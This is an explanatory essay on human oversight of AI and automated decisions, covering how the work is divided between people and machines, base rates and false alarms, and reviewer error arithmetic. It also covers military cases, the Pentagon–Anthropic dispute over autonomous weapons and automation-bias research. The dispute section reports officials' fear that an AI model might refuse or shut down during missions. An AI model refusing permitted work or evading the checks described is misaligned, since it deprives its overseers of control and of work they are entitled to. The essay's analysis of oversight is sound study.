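# Human Oversight of AI Decisions and the Effects of Being Overruled by a Machine

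## Who decides first, who can reverse it, and how mistakes are counted

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and step in when its output looks wrong or harmful. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as monitoring and intervening, and judge its success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. In their examples, which come largely from radiology, a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient, while a clinical safety officer watches the same kind of software over months for drift in its performance.

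In some jobs, a person decides first and a machine then checks the decision, sometimes in front of a crowd, and the machine's answer stands. Researchers who study human oversight have looked at these cases much less than at cases where a person checks a machine's decision.

### Four ways to divide a decision

Vendors, regulators and researchers tend to describe any mixture of person and machine as having a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a typical definition, which requires only that human input enter the process "at some level", and call it so vague as to be practically meaningless. They find older research on aircraft and remote-controlled machinery more useful. That research sorted systems by whether the machine makes its suggestion before or after the person has contributed anything, and whether it acts unless somebody halts it or waits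 for an instruction. If we also consider who has the final say, four arrangements cover most cases.

| What happens first | Who has the last word | Name | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | The person | Human in the loop | A satnav proposes a route and the driver chooses whether to take it |
| The machine acts | The person, if they step in | Human on the loop | An email filter moves a message to the junk folder and the owner moves it back |
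| The person decides | The machine | Algorithmic review | A shop assistant keys in a discount and the till cancels it |
| The machine decides | The machine | Full automation | A vending machine rejects a coin |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by whether the process can finish without a person. A person in the loop is a "gate", because no decision is made without their contribution. A person on the loop is a "switch", because the process finishes by default but the person can divert it. The scale of automation published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000 puts the two at adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If the person is busy, distracted or asleep, nothing happens at level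 5, but the machine's choice takes effect at level 6.

These names describe a person's position in the process and don't guarantee that the person is careful. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without reading it is still in the loop, because nothing would happen without the click. Usage also varies between writers. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reserves "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives decisions and a person intervenes selectively. It calls the satnav kind, where the person remains the main decision-maker, "AI in the loop".

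One product can combine several oversight arrangements. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change (in the loop), reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A person may still have influenced the braking beforehand by adjusting how readily it triggers, but that sets a rule for all emergencies and gives them no say in any particular one.

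Baseball offers a clean comparison of the last two rows. When a batter lets a pitch go by, an umpire rules whether it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate whose height depends on the batter's. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how South Korea's professional league handed all these rulings to an automated system in 2024. Major League Baseball in North America chose algorithmic review instead. Its umpires still make every call first, but since the 2026 season the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge a call immediately, and the machine's ruling is then binding. Professional tennis introduced a similar procedure twenty years earlier with Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where a ball landed.

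The challenge system in these sports adds a third party, the player. The machine reverses only the mistakes that a player contests, so many wrong calls stand, and the official gets explicit correction only on the calls that players choose to challenge. Algorithmic review doesn't by definition require a challenge; a till, for example, can check every discount.

### Overruling in two directions

To overrule is to replace a decision that the other party has already made. The psychology differs depending on whether a person overrules a machine or a machine overrules a person, mainly because the person knows different things when deciding in each case.

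A person who can overrule a machine has usually seen its output, and that output may distort their judgement. They may follow it against the evidence in front of them, which is one form of automation bias, or reject advice that was better than their own opinion. In both cases the output is information, and researchers can ask how much weight the person gave it.

An official under algorithmic review, such as a line judge, makes the call without seeing the machine's answer, so there is no machine advice to follow or resist. But knowing that the call may be reversed can still change it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) describes several possible reactions. Officials might take less care because the machine will catch their mistakes, or more care because those mistakes will be exposed in public. They might also put in the same effort but shift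 their calls to avoid whichever mistake is more unpleasant to have reversed. A reversal also influences later calls, because the official now knows that the last call was wrong and in which direction.

Almog and colleagues point out that most empirical work is about recommendations that people receive before they decide. Those findings don't automatically apply to people who decide first. A radiologist who relies too heavily on an AI's reading and an umpire who has become nervous about one kind of call may both make more mistakes. But hiding the machine's output until the person has committed to an answer could help only the radiologist, because the umpire already makes the call before seeing the output.

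### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

Many of these decisions are yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether there is an intruder on a network. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, describe four possible outcomes. The decision is correct if it is a yes when the condition is present or a no when it is absent. A false positive is a yes when the condition is absent, such as an alarm over harmless activity. A false negative is a no when the condition is present, such as an attack that an analyst dismisses. Psychologists often call a false positive a false alarm and a false negative a miss.

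Which answer counts as "positive" is a convention. The choice is obvious when detecting tumours or attacks, but less so when judging whether a tennis ball landed in or out, because neither call is an alarm. For line calls, the terms wrong "in" and wrong "out" are clearer.

How often an alarm is real depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real cases among everything the detector checks. Suppose one in 10,000 events on a company's network belongs to an attack. The company's detector flags 99 per cent of attack events and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, so its seller can truthfully call it 99 per cent accurate. Among 99,000 events, about 10 belong to attacks, and the detector flags nearly all of them. It also flags about 990 harmless events, so an analyst who checks all of the roughly 1,000 alerts will find that only about 10 are real.

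In symbols, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of real cases that the detector flags and *f* for the share of harmless cases that it flags:

share of alerts that are real = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Changing one number at a time shows which ones affect the result most. If *d* rises to a perfect 100 per cent, there are still only about ten real alerts. If *f* falls to a tenth of its value, the 990 false alerts drop to 99, so about one alert in eleven is real. If the detector stays the same but one event in 100 belongs to an attack, half the alerts are real.

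In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this arithmetic to a small computer site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. For two-thirds of alarms to be genuine, a detector that caught every trace could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. Lowering the detection rate to 70 per cent only reduced the genuine share to about 58 per cent, so false alarms matter far more than misses here. With 100 false alarms and at most two real ones a day, about 2 per cent of alarms are genuine, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when one went off. This was a judgement based on studies of power stations and factories, since there were no such experiments on security staff in 2000. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams edit their detection rules,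 still uses the arithmetic to explain why false alarms are a structural problem and not just a result of badly written rules.

Real alert queues can be worse than the invented one. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at an American supercomputing institute's security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors its computer systems and investigates possible attacks. The team had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About one alert in 10,000 was connected to a successful attack, so a typical batch of 1,000 would contain none.

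Not all the other alerts were mistakes in the ordinary sense. At least 27 per cent came from attacks that failed. Another 49 per cent were what the trade calls benign triggers, where the rule fired correctly but the activity had an acceptable reason, such as an old system that still needs an outdated version of Java. An engineer testing the rule would not call a benign trigger a "false positive", because the rule worked. The analyst who has to decide whether anything needs doing might, because it takes up time just as a plain error does.

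Despite the many alerts, eleven attacks succeeded during the four years, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of them. Eleven is a small number, and the institute runs an unusually open network for outside researchers, so the proportions will differ elsewhere. But a detector can clearly produce far too many false positives and a worrying number of false negatives at the same time.

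### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

According to signal detection theory, the standard account, competent people make both kinds of mistake because the evidence overlaps. The theory began with electronic signals and later spread through psychology and medicine. Swets and colleagues illustrate the overlap with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure in the eye. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 must come from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 could come from either, so no rule based on pressure alone will sort all such patients correctly.

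Two things determine the mistakes. The first is sensitivity, which is how well the person can tell the two kinds of case apart with the evidence available. Better images or more training can raise it. (Doctors also use "sensitivity" for the share of ill patients that a test detects, which is a different quantity.) The second is the decision threshold, which is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at an eye pressure of 30 can move to 25 and catch more of the disease, but will also wrongly diagnose more healthy patients. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, so only higher sensitivity can reduce both at once.

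Swets and colleagues quantify the tradeoff between missed cancers and false alarms in breast cancer screening. With a strict threshold, a radiologist finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a more lenient threshold, a radiologist finds 95 and wrongly flags 50. The two are about equally good at reading the images, although the second would seem more skilled to someone who heard only about the cancers found, and careless to someone who heard only about the false alarms. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d*′, converts each rate into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations, and subtracts the false-alarm value from the detection value. The result is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 for the strict threshold and 1.64 − 0 = 1.64 for the lenient one.

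The better threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad each mistake is. If 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, the lenient setting finds one or two more of them and flags about 300 more healthy women. When correct decisions do no harm, the best rule is to say yes whenever the probability of the condition exceeds the harm from a false positive divided by the combined harm from a false positive and a false negative. Flagging every woman whose chance of cancer is above 5 per cent therefore makes sense if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a cut-off of 2 per cent makes sense if it is 49 times as bad.

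People don't usually work this out, and a threshold can move unintentionally. For example, Lee and colleagues note that umpires may become less willing to call a borderline pitch a strike without getting any better at seeing where it went.

Such a change can easily escape notice, as an invented case shows. An airport tests a baggage screener with 200 bags, 100 of which contain a forbidden item. She stops 90 of those 100 for a search, along with 30 harmless bags. The airport then installs a machine that re-checks only the bags she stops. If it finds nothing, it releases the bag and shows the reversal on a screen above the queue. Some weeks later, she takes an equivalent test.

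| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bags stopped (false positives) | 30 | 10 |
| Forbidden items missed (false negatives) | 10 | 30 |
| Total mistakes | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity (*d*′) | 1.81 | 1.81 |

Her error rate is 20 per cent on both occasions and her ability to read the images hasn't changed, but the amount of evidence she wants before she stops a bag has. A manager who tracked only the error rate would conclude that the machine had not affected her. Almog and colleagues found a similar shift among tennis officials, who made more wrong calls of one type and fewer of the other, with no clear change in the total.

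Whether the airport is better off depends on how much worse a missed item is than a needless search. If it is ten times as bad, the screener's mistakes amounted to a loss of 130 units before the machine arrived (10 misses at ten units each, plus 30 searches) and 310 afterwards. The machine cannot recover any of that loss, because it never checks the bags she lets through.

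## The argument for keeping a person in high-stakes decisions

The usual argument for human oversight has five premises:

1. The machine will sometimes make a bad mistake.
2. A person has information or judgement that the machine lacks.
3. The person will notice the mistake and act in time.
4. Preventing irreversible harm is worth some delay.
5. Someone must be answerable to the people whom the decision affects.

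A person improves a machine's decisions only when the machine errs and the person knows better and steps in soon enough. How much that improvement is worth depends partly on whether the decision can be reversed. Someone could also want a person in the process to be answerable for the decisions, even if that person made them slightly worse.

### How accurate a checker has to be

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called the abilities of leading AI systems "jagged" because a system that answered expert-level science questions could still miscount the objects in a picture. Later models may not share that weakness, but such unevenness makes it hard to predict from a machine's successes where it will fail.

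People make mistakes too, often more of them, so a machine can be the better choice without being perfect. Defenders of oversight can reply that a machine tends to repeat its mistakes wherever it is used. A faulty program misreads the same kind of scan in every hospital that uses it, while a tired doctor's errors are limited to one afternoon's scans. Oversight also keeps the machine and adds a person to check it, so the relevant comparison is between the machine with a checker and the machine alone. Which does better depends on three numbers.

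Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *m* the share of its errors that the person misses, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly overturns. Assume that there are only two possible answers, so overruling a wrong one always produces the right one. The machine alone gets a share *p* of cases wrong. With a person checking, the wrong decisions are the errors that the person misses plus the new ones that the person introduces:

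share of wrong decisions with a check = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *o*

If all errors are equally bad, the check helps only when this is smaller than *p*, which means:

*p*(1 − *m*) > (1 − *p*)*o*

The left side is the errors the person catches and the right side is the errors the person creates.

Suppose the machine is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and the reviewer misses half of its errors and overturns 1 per cent of its correct outputs. In 10,000 decisions, the machine makes 200 errors. The reviewer catches 100 of them but also overturns 98 of the 9,800 correct decisions. That leaves 198 errors, two fewer than without review. If each review takes a minute, avoiding one error takes about 83 hours of work.

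This reviewer leaves 99 out of every 100 correct outputs alone, but correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of needless corrections adds up. The same base-rate effect gives security teams many false alarms.

Now suppose the machine improves until it is wrong only 0.2 per cent of the time, and the reviewer works as before. The reviewer catches 10 of the machine's 20 errors but overturns about 100 correct decisions, so total errors rise from 20 to about 110. To break even, the reviewer would have to overturn no more than about one correct decision in 1,000. With a machine that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same reviewer would cut errors from 2,000 to 1,080. A review step that reduced errors when an organisation bought a system can therefore increase them after a few upgrades, even if the reviewer performs as well as before.

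### What the person knows

Some of the best field evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes comes from a software fault in Pennsylvania. Call workers at Allegheny County's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that searched public records and produced a risk score from 1 to 20. If the program put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen some incorrect scores.

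*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores that the program should have produced. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of the cases that the program had scored too low, but only about 30 per cent of the others. Their suspicions were usually sound, since social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underscored group and for 15 per cent of the rest.

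The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They chose not to investigate 43 per cent of the cases that the program had flagged for near-mandatory investigation because of the fault, but they also chose not to investigate 34 per cent of all the cases flagged this way. Refusing to act on a correct flag should not always count as an error, because the score left out some of what the workers had to consider, including what the caller had told them and whether anyone had investigated the family recently. If every such refusal did count as an error, the check would have prevented more errors than it caused only if roughly four flags in ten were mistaken. The evidence that the workers caught cases the program had missed is much stronger than the evidence that they spared families a needless visit.

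De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why the workers could do this. They had heard the call, which the program had not processed, and could open the county's records to see the correct entries behind a faulty score. They had also learned the job before the program arrived. It is unclear whether people who started later would do as well, and a study of past records can't show which of these advantages mattered most.

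A sceptic can point out that this was an unusual fault, and that statistical predictions have beaten expert judgement in many fields for decades. On this view, people mostly add noise to a good prediction. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested a similar claim by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and a person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the combined systems.

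On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

The split is clear in one pair of tasks. The same experimenters ran both with the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI of the same accuracy.

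| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the bird pictures, accuracy rose 17 points above the AI's, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. On the hotel reviews, it fell 4 points below the AI's, so people must have changed at least 4 of every 73 correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, the second premise holds for bird pictures but not for hotel reviews, and nobody can say whether it holds for high-stakes decisions in general.

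The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and few of them were generative. The same three researchers have since built a review that updates itself, using AI agents to find and read new experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reported the same pattern across 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on much less data. The researchers' own checks on the agents' work were also small.

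The newer review found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, whereas the 2024 review had found only three experiments of that kind and no clear effect. The newer finding is a correlation across very different studies, so the division of labour may not be the cause. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that in decision tasks with checkable answers where the AI is already stronger, adding a person has repeatedly made results worse unless someone designed the collaboration with care.

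As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel review task and fewer will resemble the bird task. A defender of oversight can still reasonably reply that these averages weight all errors equally. People usually station an officer beside a weapon to prevent a rare disaster, not to raise its average accuracy by a few points. Experiments that give each person a few dozen ordinary cases include hardly any such disasters.

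### Noticing in time

Both sides of the debate take their favourite examples from military history. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later told the *Washington Post* that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

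Petrov knew what a real attack should look like, and he had a few minutes to use that knowledge. But he described his decision as a 50-50 guess, and much of the story comes from his own memory. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them.

Five years later, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this as a case of people rejecting a correct machine. In its account, the ship's Aegis combat system identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. The US Navy's 1988 investigation describes a less clear-cut case, in which Aegis supplied correct data more than an identification. The system's recordings show the aircraft climbing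 and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and had sent a military code. The military code probably came from a fighter on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, human operators failed to catch errors by the American Patriot air-defence system. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew after the system classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and that their training had not focused on identifying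 false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while areas defended by Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks. For each real attack, the system therefore had thousands of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

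In the formula's terms, Petrov caught an error, the Patriot crews missed theirs, and the crew of the *Vincennes* discarded correct information. We can't tell from three episodes how common each outcome is, especially since people remember these episodes for how they ended and rarely hear about officers who correctly left a machine alone.

The Petrov and *Vincennes* cases show that time is only part of the problem. The *Vincennes* crew had about as long as Petrov, and like him they relied on their idea of how an attack would unfold. Petrov thought an attack with five missiles made no sense. The crew, in the middle of a gun battle, expected an approaching aircraft to be hostile and interpreted the displays to fit. The outside knowledge that lets people correct a machine can also lead them to reject what the machine has got right.

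An obvious objection to the third premise is that weapons, markets and network attacks will keep getting faster while people won't. When there are only seconds to decide, a person probably can't oversee each decision and has to act earlier, by deciding where the machine may operate and what it must never do by itself. This is still a kind of human control, but it leaves no one able to notice that a particular case is odd, as Petrov did.

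### When a delay is worth it

So far the arithmetic has treated all errors as equal, which nobody believes about missiles. Let *A* be the harm that a person prevents by catching a machine error, and *B* the harm from wrongly overturning a correct output. The check then helps when:

*p*(1 − *m*) × *A* > (1 − *p*)*o* × *B*

The reviewer from the earlier example, who misses half the machine's errors and overturns 1 per cent of its correct outputs, is fairly trusting. A more suspicious reviewer with the same sensitivity (a *d*′ of 2.33) might miss only 20 per cent of the errors, but would wrongly overturn about 6.9 per cent of the correct outputs. The table gives the harm each would prevent over 10,000 decisions by the machine that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, counting one wrong overturning as one unit. A minus sign means the check does harm.

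| How much worse a machine error is | Trusting reviewer | Suspicious reviewer | Overturning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 2 | −514 | −9,600 |
| 10 times | 902 | 926 | −7,800 |
| 100 times | 9,902 | 15,326 | 10,200 |

When a machine error is ten times as bad as wrongly overruling the machine, even a mediocre reviewer who trusts the machine is clearly worth having. This is why irreversible harm justifies delay. An approval step for air strikes, for example, mostly risks losing a target that may turn up again, but it may prevent deaths.

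In the bottom row, however, where the ratio is 100 to 1, rejecting every output without looking prevents more harm than the trusting reviewer does. Once an error is more than 49 times as bad as a needless rejection, a machine that is wrong 2 per cent of the time is worse than no machine. If the harm is severe enough, almost any obstacle looks useful, even a reviewer who tosses a coin. Severity alone is therefore a reason not to act on the machine's output. Justifying a human reviewer also requires showing that the person can tell good outputs from bad ones.

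Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If a ballistic missile is on its way, a crew that waits for certainty may die, along with the people it was defending. The Patriot cases show why a single policy for all threats works poorly. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Delay is valuable mainly when it brings new evidence like this. If no new evidence can arrive before the deadline, a pause helps only if the person can make better use of the information already on the screen.

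### Someone to answer for the decision

Even if a machine outperforms every available reviewer, a family under investigation may want to know who decided to send a social worker, and to hear reasons from someone who could have decided otherwise. A person can also lose their job over the decision or apologise for it meaningfully, which software can't do. Some laws require human oversight for reasons like these.

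But people can be accountable without approving each decision. The official who bought the program could answer for its results, and so could the commander who sent an autonomous weapon into an area. This may be fairer than blaming a junior reviewer with no real power, and critics suspect that reviewers are sometimes there to take the blame. However, someone who answers for a whole system can usually explain only the policy, such as why the county uses risk scores, and not why a particular family got a visit. Only a person who looked at the case can explain that, so the accountability argument supports having a reviewer with enough time and information to form a view, but not one who only signs off on the decision.

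Holding people answerable for their decisions can also push them towards agreeing with the machine. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a high score, but not to accept it. They often rejected high scores anyway, but agreeing is easier on a busy shift when only disagreement has to be justified.

### The dispute over lethal force

All five premises are now at issue in American military policy. In the war that the United States and Israel fought against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Twenty people in an army corps had already used Maven to match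 the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand people in the Iraq war.

The US military says humans make the final calls, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington worried about the pace of AI targeting. Both may be right, because an officer can approve every strike and still have too little time to find the bad ones. Whether the approvals worked as a check depends on how many of Maven's mistakes the officers caught.

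The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each one. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and can't be relied on for the critical judgement that trained troops exercise. These are the first two premises almost word for word. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also called partly autonomous weapons vital,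 thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical in future, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

The government's case was mainly about who gets to decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in court, argued that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war, and that a supplier can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael also warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a fight. He later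 added that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction.

Such a phone call would have put the company in the loop, at least for exceptions. The restrictions themselves, however, were contract terms that applied to all missions in advance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the military had deployed it, and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

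The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on human involvement than their language suggested. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. But as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains, Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can meet that requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. A weapon could therefore satisfy the Pentagon's rule and still be what Anthropic had refused to support. Fortune (2026) noted that the dispute might depend on what each side meant by "autonomous", and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a continuing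 lack of agreement on the term.

Neither side held that a person must always approve every lethal decision. They disagreed about whether the technology was ready and, more bitterly, about who should judge that. A supplier may know more about how its model fails, but the government answers to voters for how it fights, and both considerations count.

When the talks failed, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. In August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and struck down one designation. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important missions, according to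 Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

The Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had received near-term deadlines for working out its details.

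## Automation bias and algorithm aversion: definitions and measurement

Automation bias makes people who check a machine's outputs miss more errors, and algorithm aversion makes them overturn more correct outputs. Both are hard to measure because either following or rejecting a machine can be sensible.

### What counts as automation bias

People show automation bias when they rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, although the available evidence should have led them to decide otherwise. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a falling blood pressure reading on a screen because no alarm sounded. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, as when a nurse gives a drug that the software recommends although the patient's chart records an allergy to it.

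A person can make either mistake by failing to check other information or by checking it and discounting it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, described people using a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which fits a nurse who never opens the chart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", which better fits a nurse who reads about the allergy and still sides with the software. Researchers who record only the final decision can't tell which of these happened.

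Complacency is a related idea that concerns attention rather than decisions. A complacent person watches a machine less closely than the job requires. A night guard who stops looking at the camera feeds because the motion detector is so good is complacent even if no intruder comes. He makes an omission error only when the detector misses an intruder who appears on camera. Someone can make a commission error without being complacent, by studying all the evidence and then giving the machine's answer too much weight.

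Trust is an attitude, and people don't always act on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior and notes that people may also rely on a system to save time or effort. A tired employee may accept a program's answers without having much confidence in them. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't establish automation bias.

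Automation bias is hard to distinguish from reasonable deference. Suppose an adviser is right in 95 of 100 cases, you are right in 80, and you can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Your best policy is to follow it every time. You will then make five mistakes per hundred cases, and each will look like a commission error to a later reviewer. These mistakes are evidence of bias only if information you had at the time showed that the advice was wrong.

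### From control rooms to cockpits

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered the operators of automated factories and power plants. Designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they don't practise. Operators therefore had to step in at the most difficult moments with little recent experience. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get so little practice.

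In the 1990s, Mosier and colleagues tested the idea in flight simulators. They studied airline pilots used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials, and gave them opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

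The clearest figures come from an experiment with 80 undergraduates that Skitka described in *Automation*, a report for NASA, in the late 1990s. The students flew a simplified simulator, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and gave them instructions. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right, so anyone who followed the aid against a gauge was making a clear mistake.

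The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The table shows the average number that each group handled correctly.

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 |
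| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Yet they did better overall, because the aid helped them get about 11 more ordinary events right, while they got only about 6 more wrong among the twelve on which it failed. The higher total would matter little, however, if one of those twelve failures were an engine fire.

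The students also trusted the aid less than their behaviour suggests. They estimated that its instructions were correct 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who gave lower estimates made fewer errors of both kinds, but they gave those estimates after the session, so some may have made fewer errors because they distrusted the aid, while others may have distrusted it because they had noticed its mistakes.

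In a follow-up with 144 students, explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One plausible reason is that an instruction from the automated aid reminds people to check it, but they have no cue to check when the aid stays silent.

### Why agreement rates prove nothing

Suppose two reviewers each accept 90 per cent of a machine's yes-or-no decisions, and the machine is right 90 per cent of the time. In 100 cases, the first reviewer overrules exactly the ten wrong decisions and finishes with no mistakes. The second overrules ten decisions at random. On average, nine of those ten were right and one was wrong, so the second reviewer adds nine errors, leaves nine of the machine's errors in place, and finishes with 18 mistakes despite having the same agreement rate as the first.

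A reviewer who accepts all of a machine's advice may have done nothing wrong if all of it was correct. A test of automation bias therefore needs cases in which the experimenters know the advice is wrong.

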